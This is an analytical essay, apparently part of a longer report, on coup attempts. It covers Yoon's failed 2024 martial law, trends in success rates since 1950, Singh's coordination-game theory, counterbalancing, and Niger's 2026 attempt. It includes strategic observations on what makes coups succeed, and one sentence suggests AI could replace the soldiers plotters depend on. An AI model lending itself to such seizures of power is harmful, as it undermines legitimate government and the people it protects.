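President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea commanded the army, but his declaration of martial law still failed within about six hours. According to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*, he declared it at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. The National Assembly voted unanimously to demand its repeal just after 1:00 a.m., and Yoon announced on television at about 4:30 a.m. that he would comply.

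His immediate target was the Assembly, which the opposition controlled after a landslide win that year. The political scientist Aurel Croissant writes in *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (OPB, 2025) that the aim was to stop another branch of government from doing its constitutional job and holding the government to account. According to GIGA (2025), elite military units had orders to occupy key institutions.

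Yoon had troops and a formal decree, but he lacked most of the other advantages on Zhu's list. He did not control the legislature. He also moved suddenly, seemingly without first getting the support of his own party's leaders, which Chin and Wright call very unusual. They attribute most failed self-coups to defections by military and party elites, and emphasize that party leaders united against Yoon.

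The vote count suggests that defections from Yoon's party were not decisive that night. Of the Assembly's 300 members, 190 were present, and 18 belonged to his party. The other 172 were already a majority of the full Assembly, but they had to get into the building and vote before soldiers could stop them.

Two other accounts put more weight on this race. 38 North's *K-Coup and its Limits* (2025) points out that the Assembly convened before troops could block it, and that parts of the military undermined Yoon while others supported him. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* gives much of the credit to citizens who delayed the troops, some by standing in front of armored vehicles. It argues that without them, soldiers might have arrested lawmakers before the vote. The Constitutional Court unanimously upheld Yoon's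 impeachment on 4 April 2025.

If the outcome depended on a couple of hours' delay, Yoon's failure is weak evidence that self-coups in established democracies are bound to fail. A president who had sealed off the Assembly before making the announcement might have succeeded. Park Chung-hee in 1972 and Chun Doo-hwan in 1980 carried out successful self-coups in South Korea, although the country had much less experience of democracy then.

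Yoon's attempt does not meet Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, because he was already the chief executive. It would not meet Zhu's either, because the decree did not extend his term. Marshall and Marshall flag self-coups separately from coups, but only when the leader goes on to impose an autocratic regime, so their data can't be used to calculate how often self-coups fail.

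## Has the success rate changed since 1950?

Coup attempts have become much rarer since the 1960s, but there is no clear sign that they have become more or less likely to succeed. News outlets have reported both a rise and a fall in the success rate. After the failed coup in Turkey in July 2016, Quartz's *Coups d'etat have become less common but more successful* cited Powell and Thyne's 2011 article for the rise. GZERO Media's *The Graphic Truth* (2022) described attempts in recent decades as "both less common and less successful". Recent periods contain so few attempts that luck can change the success rate a lot in either direction.

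### The number of attempts

In Powell and Thyne's data, coup attempts peaked in the mid-1960s, rose again to smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s, and then fell. Twelve coups succeeded worldwide in 1963 and 12 more in 1966, compared with about 12 in total since the start of 2020.

Coup attempts fell 70 percent, from 8.3 a year between 1950 and 2002 (439 in total) to 2.5 a year between 2003 and 2023 (52 in total). The risk to any one government fell even more, because there are far more countries now than in 1950.

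Africa followed the same path until a recent reversal. *African coups in the COVID-19 era*, using the Colpus data, reports between 37 and 44 attempts on the continent in each decade from the 1960s to the 1990s, then 23 in the 2000s and 21 in the 2010s. Africa had no attempts in 2007 or 2018, the first years without one in more than half a century. At the peak in the 1960s, nearly 30 percent of African states had experienced an attempt in the previous two years. That share was below 2 percent by 2018 but had risen to 13 percent by the end of 2022.

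### The share that succeeded

In Powell and Thyne's data, the success rate peaked around 1970 and again around 1980, then declined until about 2000. These peaks came at different times from the peaks in attempts. In the early 1990s, for example, attempts became more frequent while the success rate was falling.

The rate then jumped to 67 percent, with 12 of 18 attempts succeeding from 2003 to 2010. Quartz reported this rise, but by 2016 the figures were more than five years old.

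Pew Research Center, by contrast, found that the success rate had fallen in the Systemic Peace list. Only a quarter of the 24 attempts between 2010 and November 2017 succeeded, compared with well over half of those between 1946 and 1969.

Both samples are very small. The usual formula for the margin of error is unreliable with so few cases, so the ranges below come from a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. As before, p is the success rate and n the number of attempts, and z is 1.96:

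range = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

12 of 18: 44 to 84 percent

6 of 24: 12 to 45 percent

The range for 2003–2010 includes 50 percent. If every attempt had an even chance, 18 attempts would still produce at least 12 successes about 12 percent of the time. The range for 2010–2017 includes 40.7 percent, the average for the whole Systemic Peace list. At that rate, 24 attempts would produce six or fewer successes about 8 percent of the time. Luck is a better explanation than these percentages suggest, because nobody chose the periods at random. Powell and Thyne started counting in 2003 because the rate went up then.

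The 67 and 25 percent success rates come from different lists, and Systemic Peace includes many more failures, so the two figures don't establish that the success rate fell that far. If both came from one list, luck would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred.

### One list from 1950 to 2023

A fairer comparison uses a single dataset, and Powell and Thyne's totals can be split into four periods by subtraction. Their update added 34 attempts after 2010, 18 of them successful. Powell told Index on Censorship that Africa had 13 attempts from 2021 to 2023, eight of them successful. Adding Mali in 2020 and Myanmar in 2021 gives 10 successes in 15 attempts for 2020–2023, which leaves eight successes in 19 attempts for 2011–2019.

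| Period | Attempts | Per year | Succeeded | Success rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–2002 | 439 | 8.3 | 215 | 49% | 44–54% |
| 2003–2010 | 18 | 2.3 | 12 | 67% | 44–84% |
| 2011–2019 | 19 | 2.1 | 8 | 42% | 23–64% |
| 2020–2023 | 15 | 3.8 | 10 | 67% | 42–85% |

The last two rows are approximate because they are based on the assumption that the update changed nothing before 2011 and that the dataset has no other attempts from 2020 to 2023. A single classification can also change the rate. Quartz points out that Powell and Thyne's data include Ukraine's 2014 revolution, which arguably wasn't a coup. Without it, the success rate for 2011–2019 would be 39 percent instead of 42.

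The success rate rose, fell and rose again, and the ranges for all three recent periods include 50 percent. From 2003 to 2023, 58 percent of attempts succeeded (30 of 52), nine percentage points above the rate for 1950–2002. If the underlying rate had never changed, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 23 percent of the time. The data are therefore consistent with either no change or a modest rise. The number of attempts, however, has fallen by far too much for chance to explain.

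In the Colpus data for Africa, the trend depends heavily on the starting year. Eight of 23 attempts succeeded in the 2000s (35 percent), 10 of 21 in the 2010s (48 percent) and seven of 11 from 2020 to 2022 (64 percent). This rise starts from an unusually low rate in the 2000s, since the published ranges for the 1960s to the 1990s imply a combined rate between 44 and 61 percent. Worldwide, by contrast, plotters did well from 2003 onward.

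The Systemic Peace list provides the best evidence of a long-term decline in success. Even the top of the range for 2010–2017, 45 percent, is below the "well over half" that Pew gives for 1946–1969. Better reporting may explain some of that fall. If early failures were more likely to go unrecorded than recent ones, the recorded early success rate is too high. Powell and Thyne tested their own sources for this bias and found none, but their tests were weak.

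### The wave since 2020

The table lists the coup attempts from January 2020 to 5 December 2026 that fit Powell and Thyne's definition reasonably well.

| Year | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Mali (August) | – |
| 2021 | Myanmar (February), Chad (April), Mali (May), Guinea (September), Sudan (October) | Niger (March), Sudan (September) |
| 2022 | Burkina Faso (January and September) | Guinea-Bissau (February), São Tomé and Príncipe (November) |
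| 2023 | Niger (July), Gabon (August) | – |
| 2024 | – | Bolivia (June) |
| 2025 | Madagascar (October), Guinea-Bissau (November) | Benin (December) |
| 2026 | – | Niger (August) |
| Total | 12 | 7 |

Three of these came within two months of each other in late 2025. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*, by the coup researchers Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell, describes all three. In Madagascar the army took over after youth protests. In Guinea-Bissau officers deposed President Umaro Sissoco Embaló days after an election that both he and his main opponent claimed to have won. In Benin soldiers announced on state television on 7 December that they had taken over, but the government was back in full control a day later.

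The Cline Center withdrew a release of its data because it had wrongly labeled one event a conspiracy. The event seems to have been the coup in Guinea-Bissau, since its code number ends in the date of that coup, 26 November 2025. One mistake hardly matters among 1,161 events, but recent rates are based on fewer events. Changing one of the 12 successes in the table to a failure would lower the rate by five points.

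The attempt in Niger on 29 August is the only one of 2026 that fits the definition. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and jihadist insurgents began an offensive against Mali's junta in April. Neither event was a coup, because foreigners did the main work in Venezuela and insurgents did it in Mali.

Nigeria, by contrast, is missing from the table because an alleged plot there never became an open attempt to seize power. Premium Times' *How Alleged Coup Leader's Hidden Motivation Led Him Into Arrest Trap* (2026) reports that the authorities arrested an army colonel over the alleged plot in 2025.

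#### How high is the recent success rate?

For Africa alone, Ben Hammou and Powell count 11 successes and five failures from 2020 to December 2025:

11 / (11 + 5) = 68.8 percent (range 44 to 86 percent)

*Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) gives the same 11 successes and attributes them to Powell and Thyne's dataset. The number of failures is less certain. The list Powell gave Index on Censorship already had five failures by the end of 2023, so Benin should have been the sixth. Sudan probably explains the difference. In April 2023, a paramilitary force there turned on the army and started a civil war. Powell's earlier list includes this as a failed coup, and dropping it would bring the total back to five. Keeping it would lower the African success rate to 64.7 percent.

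The worldwide table gives a slightly lower rate:

12 / (12 + 7) = 63.2 percent (range 41 to 81 percent)

Even this rate may be too high, because most of the doubtful cases were failures. These failures include Sudan in 2023, attacks in Sierra Leone in November 2023, fighting between security forces in Guinea-Bissau a few days later, and an exiled politician's assault on government buildings in the Democratic Republic of Congo in May 2024. Counting all four as failed coups would lower the rate to 52 percent (12 of 23). Chad in 2021 is a doubtful success, although Powell counts it. Excluding Chad as well would lower the rate to exactly half.

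It will take a long time to find out whether the rate has really risen. Suppose the true success rate is now 65 percent. For the usual margin of error to exclude one half, there would have to be about 39 attempts with that result:

n = 1.96² × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.15² ≈ 39

At the pace since 2020, that many attempts would take about 14 years.

#### Was it a wave of attempts or of successes?

In 2021 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned of an "epidemic" of coups. Africa had 11 attempts from 2020 to 2022, or 3.7 a year, which matches the rate in its slowest decade between 1960 and 2000. Attempts then became less frequent, with only six of those in the table taking place in Africa over the next four years.

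Over the whole period since 2020, Africa has had about 2.5 attempts a year, only slightly more than the 2.1 a year Colpus records for the 2010s. Successful coups increased by more, from 1.0 to 1.6 a year. A successful coup gets much more attention than a failed one, so a run of successes can look like a surge in attempts. The numbers are small, though, and the count of successes could have looked ordinary if loyal troops had stopped a few more coups.

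### Explanations for the trend

Researchers and journalists have offered several explanations for the decline in coups after the Cold War and the increase after 2020. The evidence for these explanations almost always concerns how often people attempt coups. None of the works discussed here tests whether the same causes changed the share of attempts that succeeded.

#### The end of the Cold War

GZERO Media attributes the fall in both attempts and success partly to the end of the Cold War, when the superpowers lost interest in backing coups against governments they disliked. Losing that backing could directly lower the success rate, since foreign money and intelligence help plotters win. But Ben Hammou and Powell note that the United States and Britain also helped allied monarchies in the Middle East survive coup plots in the 1950s and 1960s. When outside powers withdrew, both plotters and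 governments lost some of their help, and it isn't obvious who lost more.

#### Sanctions and aid

According to research summarized in *African coups in the COVID-19 era*, the end of the Cold War also meant that Western donors no longer had to compete with the Soviet Union for allies, so they could make aid depend on democratic reform. The African Union, launched in 2002, helped make coups less acceptable. Researchers credited sanctions and the refusal to recognize new juntas with deterring plotters, especially in countries that relied on Western aid.

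Deterrence explains why fewer people attempt coups, but it has no obvious effect on who wins once a coup has begun, because sanctions usually come later. After the 2020 coup in Mali, for example, the African Union and the West African bloc ECOWAS suspended the country, ECOWAS closed its borders with Mali, and the United States suspended military aid. The pressure got the junta to promise a return to civilian rule, but it didn't put President Keïta back in office. ECOWAS lifted its sanctions in October, less than two months after the coup, which by then had long counted as a success under the seven-day rule.

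Sanctions might still affect whether a coup succeeds if officers deciding which side to join expect a junta to be short of money and allies. That idea would be worth testing, but it is different from the claim that sanctions deter coup attempts.

#### Weaker penalties

To explain the increase after 2020, Ben Hammou and Powell emphasize that penalties for coups have become weaker. Other governments hardly reacted when Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe in 2017, and they responded only mildly to Chad's takeover in 2021. Southern Africa's regional organization came to accept Madagascar's new leader after initial condemnation. African Union rules forbid coup leaders to run in the elections that follow, but the rulers of Chad and Gabon ran anyway and faced virtually no consequences.

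These cases make it plausible that a successful coup is more rewarding now than it was in the early 2000s, but they don't show that any particular coup was more likely to succeed. The argument also relies on selected examples, and Mali did face sanctions in 2020, near the start of the wave.

#### Imitation

Researchers disagree more about whether coups spread from one country to another. Cross-national studies have found little firm evidence that they do. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that recent plotters draw mainly on their own countries' histories of military intervention, and that neighboring countries have coups at similar times because they share problems such as insurgency and weak government. Michael Miller and colleagues also conclude that plotters pay more attention to conditions at home than to coups abroad. *African coups in the COVID-19 era* found relatively little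 evidence of direct imitation in the coup attempts of 2020–2022.

Ben Hammou and Powell think these studies look for imitation over too short a time, often one to three years. Their example is Egypt's Free Officers, the nationalist soldiers who overthrew King Farouk in 1952. The first successful copy, in Iraq, came six years later, after Gamal Abdel Nasser had become a hero across the region. Others followed in Yemen, Libya and Sudan between 1962 and 1969. In their view, plotters wait until a coup looks worth the risk and they have the means to carry it out.

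The objection about timing is fair, but a longer window makes the theory harder to refute. If one coup can inspire another after six or even 17 years, nearly any coup in a coup-prone region will follow one that could have inspired it.

Rulers also learn from other countries' coups, so imitation could increase the number of plots while making each one less likely to succeed. Governments in Jordan and Saudi Arabia uncovered conspiracies between 1955 and 1969, and some were better prepared than others to stop them. Those thwarted conspiracies count as plots, however, so they would not lower the success rate for overt attempts.

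#### Conditions at home

Countries that had coup attempts from 2020 to 2022 were disproportionately poor and had a recent history of coups, according to *African coups in the COVID-19 era*. Islamist insurgencies may have contributed in West Africa, but not elsewhere. Ben Hammou argues in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that fighting an insurgency can also turn soldiers against a junta that promised to defeat it, which would make further attempts more likely.

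Public opinion might also matter for success, since soldiers may be less willing to fight for an unpopular president. In Benin, where the coup failed, surveys by Afrobarometer, an African polling network, found that support for army rule rose from less than 11 percent in the round ending in 2013 to 19 percent by 2021, and then to about a third, though most people still opposed it. In Madagascar, where the coup succeeded, more than 60 percent of people said in 2024 that the army could remove leaders who abused their power. Two cases are too few to show whether public opinion affects the outcome.

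## Which attempts succeed, and why?

Soldiers may decide whether to fight for an unpopular president based less on what they think of him than on what they expect other soldiers to do. Singh makes this argument in *Seizing Power*, a 2014 book about how coups unfold. Singh compiled data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants.

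Singh wanted to replace two older views of coups. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of his book, describes them as the view that a coup is a battle, which the stronger or more skillful side wins, and the view that it is a violent kind of election, which the side with more support wins. Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana told him their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They picked the side that seemed more likely to win, out of self-interest and because they felt responsible for their soldiers.

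### A game with two armed units

Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, which Good Authority describes as a situation where everyone has an incentive to do what the others are doing. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz identifies the game as the "battle of the sexes", in which two players want to end up in the same place but disagree about where.

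Suppose unit A would like a new government and unit B prefers the current one. Each has to join the coup or stay loyal without knowing what the other will do. If they choose different sides, they will have to fight, which is the worst outcome for both. The payoffs below, with A's listed first, are made up for illustration.

| | B joins | B stays loyal |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A stays loyal | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

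Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither unit can do better by switching sides alone. If both join, B gets 1 and would get 0 by holding out. If both stay loyal, A gets 1 and would get 0 by rebelling. (There is also an equilibrium in which both units choose at random, but it breaks down if either gets the slightest hint of what the other will do.) The units' preferences are the same in both stable outcomes, so we can't predict from preferences alone whether the coup will succeed.

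Beliefs can. Let q be the probability, in B's estimation, that A will join. B can expect a payoff of q × 1 from joining and (1 − q) × 3 from staying loyal, so it joins if:

q > 3(1 − q), or q > 3/4

B stays loyal if it thinks there is an even chance that A will join. If something persuades B that the chance is 80 percent, B joins a coup it dislikes. By the same calculation, A will abandon a coup it likes if it thinks the chance that B will join is below 1/4. Beliefs about who will join can therefore let unpopular plotters win or make popular ones lose.

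It also explains why plotters so often try to seize the radio or television station first. A commander who gets a private phone call doesn't know what other commanders have heard. After a broadcast, he knows that they have all heard the same thing, and that they know he has heard it too. Singh argues that the content of the broadcast is crucial. He says plotters should use it to announce that they have already won and that the important units are with them, rather than to justify their cause. The announcement may become true if enough officers believe it. Singh thinks Hugo Chávez's coup attempt in Venezuela failed, despite widespread support, because the plotters' message was garbled.

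A meeting of commanders can do the same work as a broadcast, since each officer in the room can see the others agree. Senior generals have an advantage here because they can call such a meeting without arousing suspicion. If they settle everything beforehand, they may not need to move any troops. Thailand's army used no tanks in its coup of May 2014, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*

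The theory fits the fact that most coups shed little blood. Officers who think they are losing usually surrender or flee, because neither side wants a civil war in a country it hopes to govern.

### The rank of the plotters

Singh grouped coups by the rank of their leaders. Coups from the top are usually led by generals. Coups from the middle are led by majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who command the fighting units, and coups from the bottom are led by enlisted men and officers up to captain. Of the 471 attempts he studied, 197 came from the middle or the bottom. He found that the chance of success rose with rank, and he argues that this is because senior officers have the connections and influence to make a coup's success look certain.

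*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) measures this with a newer dataset of 477 military coup attempts from 1950 to 2017. It classifies plotters by their place in politics rather than by rank alone. "Elite officers" are defense ministers, chiefs of staff, heads of the armed services and members of ruling juntas. Everyone else is a "combat officer". Egypt's 1952 coup counts as a combat officer coup even though a general, Muhammad Naguib, took part, because Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser led it from outside the political elite. When Nasser pushed Naguib aside in 1954, he was still a colonel but also belonged to the junta, so that coup counts as an elite coup.

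The two groups had very different success rates:

elite officers: 146 / 191 = 76.4 percent

combat officers: 83 / 286 = 29.0 percent

The margins of error are about 6 and 5 percentage points, so chance can't account for a gap of 47 points. The overall success rate in this dataset is 48 percent, but an estimate for a particular coup should take into account who is leading it.

Who leads the attempts may also explain why some regions have higher success rates. The last column below shows the rate each region would have if its elite and combat officers had succeeded at the same rates as those groups did worldwide.

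| Region | Attempts | Led by combat officers | Actual success rate | Expected from the mix of leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 181 | 119 | 45.9% | 45.3% |
| Americas | 142 | 82 | 50.0% | 49.1% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 77 | 48 | 46.8% | 46.9% |
| Asia | 62 | 28 | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Europe | 15 | 9 | 26.7% | 48.0% |

Outside Europe, which had only 15 attempts, the expected and actual success rates are within two percentage points of each other. This is only modest support, because the regional differences were small enough to be due to chance. Still, Asia has the highest success rate and is the only region where elite officers led most of the attempts.

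Changes in who leads coups don't explain the higher success rates of some recent years. Combat officers led 36 of the 54 attempts after 2000, a larger share than before, which should have lowered the overall success rate to about 45 percent. In Powell and Thyne's data, 54 percent of the attempts from 2003 to 2019 succeeded, but with only 37 attempts, the difference between 45 and 54 percent could easily be chance.

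It is less clear why rank matters so much. Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, points out that higher rank may bring more hard power. A general can usually order more soldiers into the street than a captain can, so rank would predict success even if coups were battles. Junior officers may also be more willing to act when the odds are poor.

Coders may also have recorded some failed elite coups as the work of junior officers, because senior officers have good reason to claim a role in a coup that succeeded and deny one in a coup that failed. But to erase the gap, coders would have to have misclassified about 113 of the 203 failed combat officer coups, which seems implausible.

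### The Soviet Union, August 1991

The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 is the best case for separating Singh's theory from the battle view, because the stronger side lost. A committee that included the vice president, the defense minister and the head of the KGB tried to take over from Mikhail Gorbachev. Rabinowitz notes that all the high-level officers supported the coup. The plotters also had much more force available than their main opponent, Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, whose supporters held the parliament building in Moscow.

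Yeltsin's side fought mainly with information, some of it false. In Singh's account, as Orbach summarizes it, Yeltsin's side convinced the army, the public and the political elite that the plotters were decrepit old generals with no support, and that officers and soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. As a result, the plotters themselves became almost certain that their troops would disobey an order to attack the parliament, so they canceled the attack at the last moment. The coup fell apart soon afterward.

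The plotters had the formal power to give the order, but they needed other people to carry it out. AI might reduce that dependence if it could do the soldiers' work. In terms of the game, Yeltsin lowered everyone's estimate of how many units would join, until even the coup's leaders thought too few would.

This is strong evidence against the view that the better-armed side wins, but weaker evidence against the view that coups work like elections. If the soldiers would have refused to attack because they sympathized with Yeltsin or thought it wrong to shoot civilians, then the plotters were right to doubt them, and misinformation mattered less than Singh thinks.

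### How much does the theory explain?

Orbach accepts that coordination matters but disputes Singh's claim that ideology doesn't. He offers two cases from before 1950, when Singh's data begin. In one, the German plot of 20 July 1944, the conspirators assured other officers that the whole army had joined them. This had some effect while nobody knew whether Hitler was alive. But the conspirators failed to capture the radio stations, and Joseph Goebbels announced on the air that Hitler had survived. After that, no assurance of support was credible, because both sides assumed that German soldiers would not follow a coup while Hitler lived.

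In Japan in February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers assassinated political leaders and occupied much of central Tokyo. The army's senior leaders were divided at first, and some undecided officers considered joining. Then Emperor Hirohito, whose authority even the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to put the rebellion down and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. The rebels' senior allies abandoned them, and the rebellion collapsed within days.

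Both cases fit the core of Singh's theory better than Orbach suggests. Officers who expected everyone else to obey Hitler or the emperor had a reason to obey too, whatever they privately thought. But the cases also show that a good broadcast can't convince soldiers of just anything. Soldiers predict what others will do partly from what they know of their loyalties, so ideology affects the outcome by shaping these expectations, even if no officer acts on his own convictions.

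The failed coup in Turkey in July 2016 is harder for the theory to explain. The plotters seized the state broadcaster and announced that they were in charge, roughly as Singh would have advised. But President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was still free and spoke to the country through an aide's iPhone. All the major opposition parties denounced the coup, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that a single broadcast can no longer decide the outcome in a country with many channels and social media, and that Singh was wrong to dismiss street demonstrations.

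A supporter of Singh could reply that the Turkish broadcast failed because it did not convince people. The same could be said of every failed coup, so the theory is hard to test unless someone judges the message before learning the result. Rabinowitz finds a similar difficulty in one of Singh's cases. Singh argues that a 1967 attempt in Ghana nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled the flow of information. Yet by his account it failed when officers loyal to the government arrested them, which looks more like a result of loyalty.

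Singh's statistical evidence is also indirect. Nobody can measure what thousands of officers believed during 471 coups, so he used the plotters' rank and the outcomes of earlier coups in the same country, both of which should affect those beliefs. Past successes, for example, should make a new coup look more likely to win. Rabinowitz doubts this link because officers could easily blame earlier failures on incompetent leaders. Singh's detailed case studies cover only seven coups in Ghana and one in the Soviet Union, a narrow basis for a general theory.

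### Rival armed units

Rulers who fear their armies often take precautions, which researchers call coup-proofing. One method, counterbalancing, is to build up armed forces outside the army's chain of command, such as a presidential guard, a militarized police force or a party militia.

*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) found that counterbalancing the military with other armed organizations, such as a presidential guard, makes coups less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers an incentive to resist rather than because plotters find it harder to coordinate with more organizations. A new government may disband a presidential guard that served the old one, so the guard can lose even by joining the winning side.

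The game changes if unit B is a presidential guard whose payoff from joining a successful coup is −1 instead of 1. B now does better by staying loyal whatever A does. If A rebels, B gets 0 from fighting and −1 from joining. If A stays loyal, B gets 3 from loyalty and 0 from rebelling alone. A knows this, so it stays loyal too. This is now the only stable outcome, and no broadcast can change it unless the plotters can promise the guard a future under the new government. Real plotters may still attempt a coup because they misjudge the guard or think they can defeat it.

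De Bruin later expanded the study into a book. She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, media stories and other sources to build a dataset on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, as she explains in *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021). She also examined 16 coup attempts closely, of which 12 failed and four succeeded. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that resistance by rival units was much more prominent in these cases than coordination problems. The book covers traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has, so its findings may not carry over to stable democracies.

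#### Fewer attempts or fewer successes?

In *Coups and Conflict*, Powell (2012) estimated the effects of several kinds of coup-proofing between 1961 and 2008. Countries where people attempt coups are not a random sample, so Powell used a Heckman selection model. It estimates the chance of a coup attempt in a given country and year, and the chance that an attempt succeeds, while allowing for unmeasured factors that might affect both.

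The table gives the main results. The percentages compare a country at the 20th percentile of each measure with one at the 80th, except in the last row, where Powell does not specify the range.

| Measure | Chance of an attempt in a year | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending per soldier | 3.3% → 1.9% | Lower |
| Armored vehicles per soldier | 31% lower | No clear effect |
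| Paramilitary share of armed personnel | No clear effect | 31% lower |
| Counterbalancing, combining the number and size of rival forces | No clear effect | 69% → 36% |
| Number of forces able to fight on the ground | No clear effect | 77% → 22% |

Money and equipment seem mostly to make soldiers less willing to attempt a coup. Rival forces seem to make attempts fail without making them rarer. Both can protect a ruler about equally well. Suppose that there is a 3 percent chance of an attempt each year. Moving from weak to strong counterbalancing cuts the yearly chance of a *successful* coup by nearly half:

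0.03 × 0.69 = 2.1 percent

0.03 × 0.36 = 1.1 percent

Even if half of all attempts succeeded regardless of spending, higher spending per soldier would cut the risk of a successful coup from about 1.7 to 1.0 percent. The success rate would stay at one half, so it would not show that the ruler had become safer.

The estimate in the last row uses a count that Pilster and Böhmelt developed for 1970 to 1999, which leaves out forces with no real ability to stop a coup, such as maritime police. This count can still mislead because it ignores the size of each force. Togo and Kenya each had one paramilitary force that could fight on the ground, but Togo's was less than a tenth the size of its army, while Kenya's was a quarter the size of the army and had a reputation for being able to crush it single-handedly. Powell therefore also measured the paramilitaries' share of personnel. The estimated effect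 is smaller with that measure but is in the same direction.

#### Conflicting results on attempts

Powell's published article from the same year, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, uses the same kind of model for 1961 to 2000 and describes both military spending and counterbalancing as effective deterrents of "coup activity". In the dissertation, counterbalancing has no clear effect on attempts. The findings may differ because the two studies cover different years, or because "coup activity" includes the success of coups as well as attempts.

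De Bruin agrees with the dissertation that counterbalancing does not deter attempts. She also found that creating a new rival force raises the risk of an attempt in the following year, probably because the army resents it. This could explain why worse odds of success don't reduce the number of attempts, since plotters become more aggrieved as well as more cautious. New militias and intelligence services were associated with more attempts in the following year, but new presidential guards and militarized police forces had no statistically significant effect.

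In Kenya, President Daniel arap Moi reshuffled the army in favor of his own ethnic group, the Kalenjin. In 1982 members of the air force, which other groups still dominated, attempted a coup and failed. De Bruin includes Moi's Kenya among the cases where counterbalancing affected the outcome.

All of these findings are associations, because countries don't get presidential guards at random. A ruler who expects a coup may build a rival force, so the risk of a coup could lead to the force rather than the force leading to coup attempts. De Bruin acknowledges that this could explain the extra attempts. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) takes up a related possibility, that failed coups affect whether dictators later divide their forces. A dictator who has survived several attempts might have both more rival units and a record of failed coups simply because he is good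 at staying in power.

The evidence linking rival forces to failed coups is stronger. De Bruin and Powell found the link using different data, there is a plausible mechanism, and in the case studies, rival units fought the plotters. I think the direction of the effect is likely right, but the estimates of its size are rough.

### Regime type, the economy and protest

Researchers have studied what causes coup attempts much more than what makes them succeed. In *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016) tested 66 proposed causes with monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. They ran more than three million regressions to see which factors still predicted coup attempts when combined with different variables. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence generally did, but most of the other factors did not. But the researchers deliberately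 did not distinguish successful coups from failed ones.

The same is true of the best-known findings about regime type. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Qi 2024) found that military regimes made up 5.6 percent of country-years since 1950 but faced over 22 percent of coup attempts, about four times their share. Regimes built around one leader made up 13 percent of country-years and faced 23 percent of attempts. Dominant-party regimes made up 22.6 percent of country-years but faced only 16.7 percent of attempts.

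Democracy may matter more for the outcome. Gassebner and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Curtis Bell, who found that democracy affects whether coups succeed but not whether they occur. In theory its effect could go either way, because democracies tend to have more legitimacy but autocrats can spend more on preventing coups. Powell and Singh both found that strong democracies and strong autocracies faced fewer attempts than the mixed regimes in between.

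Studies have produced conflicting results on how the economy affects coups. Singh found more attempts in poorer countries, and Gassebner and colleagues found more when growth was slow. In Powell's models, neither income nor growth had a significant effect on attempts. Two of those models suggest that coups are *more* likely to succeed when the economy is growing, but the result does not hold in the others and may well be a fluke.

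Protest could help or hurt plotters, depending on whom the protesters support. Brett Casper and Scott Tyson argued in 2014 that large protests act as a public signal that helps members of the elite coordinate against a leader. As with a broadcast, every officer can see a crowd in the capital and knows that the others see it too. Their theory is mainly about why coups begin, but it should also apply once one is under way. The crowds in Turkey showed soldiers that the coup was in trouble, and the protesters in Madagascar in 2025 may have shown soldiers there that the president was in trouble.

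Singh argues that civilians hardly matter unless they can influence officers. That may be right, but a large crowd can influence officers, so the claim gives protesters more of a role than it seems to.

### Niger, 29 August 2026

The recent coup attempt in Niger involved nearly all of these factors. It began at about 1 a.m. on Saturday, 29 August, with heavy gunfire at Base 101, a military air base beside the airport in the capital, Niamey. According to RFI's *des forces spéciales de l'armée nigérienne à l'Africa Corps russe* (2026), most of the rebels came from the army's special forces, and some had traveled to the capital from the Tillabéri and Dosso regions. Their usual job was fighting jihadists. Ben Hammou, in allAfrica, describes reports that younger, junior officers and frontline soldiers were involved, and points to anger about heavy losses and about their lack of influence over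 how the junta fought the war.

They captured the base and held it until Saturday evening, but their other attacks failed. The presidential guard drove them back from the palace. They blocked access to the state television station, and Ehigiator (2026), in *Niger Junta Regains Control As Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace*, reports that it went off the air for just over an hour and returned around 10:00 a.m. The junta could then broadcast again, and state television carried a statement by the defense minister that his forces had gradually taken back control. The rebels had hoped other army units would join them, but none did.

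The presidential guard stayed loyal to the junta's leader, General Abdourahamane Tiani. In 2023, Tiani had used the same guard, which he then commanded, to overthrow President Mohamed Bazoum. A force that protects a ruler from the army is also well placed to remove him, and this danger is easy to miss in statistics on the average effect of counterbalancing.

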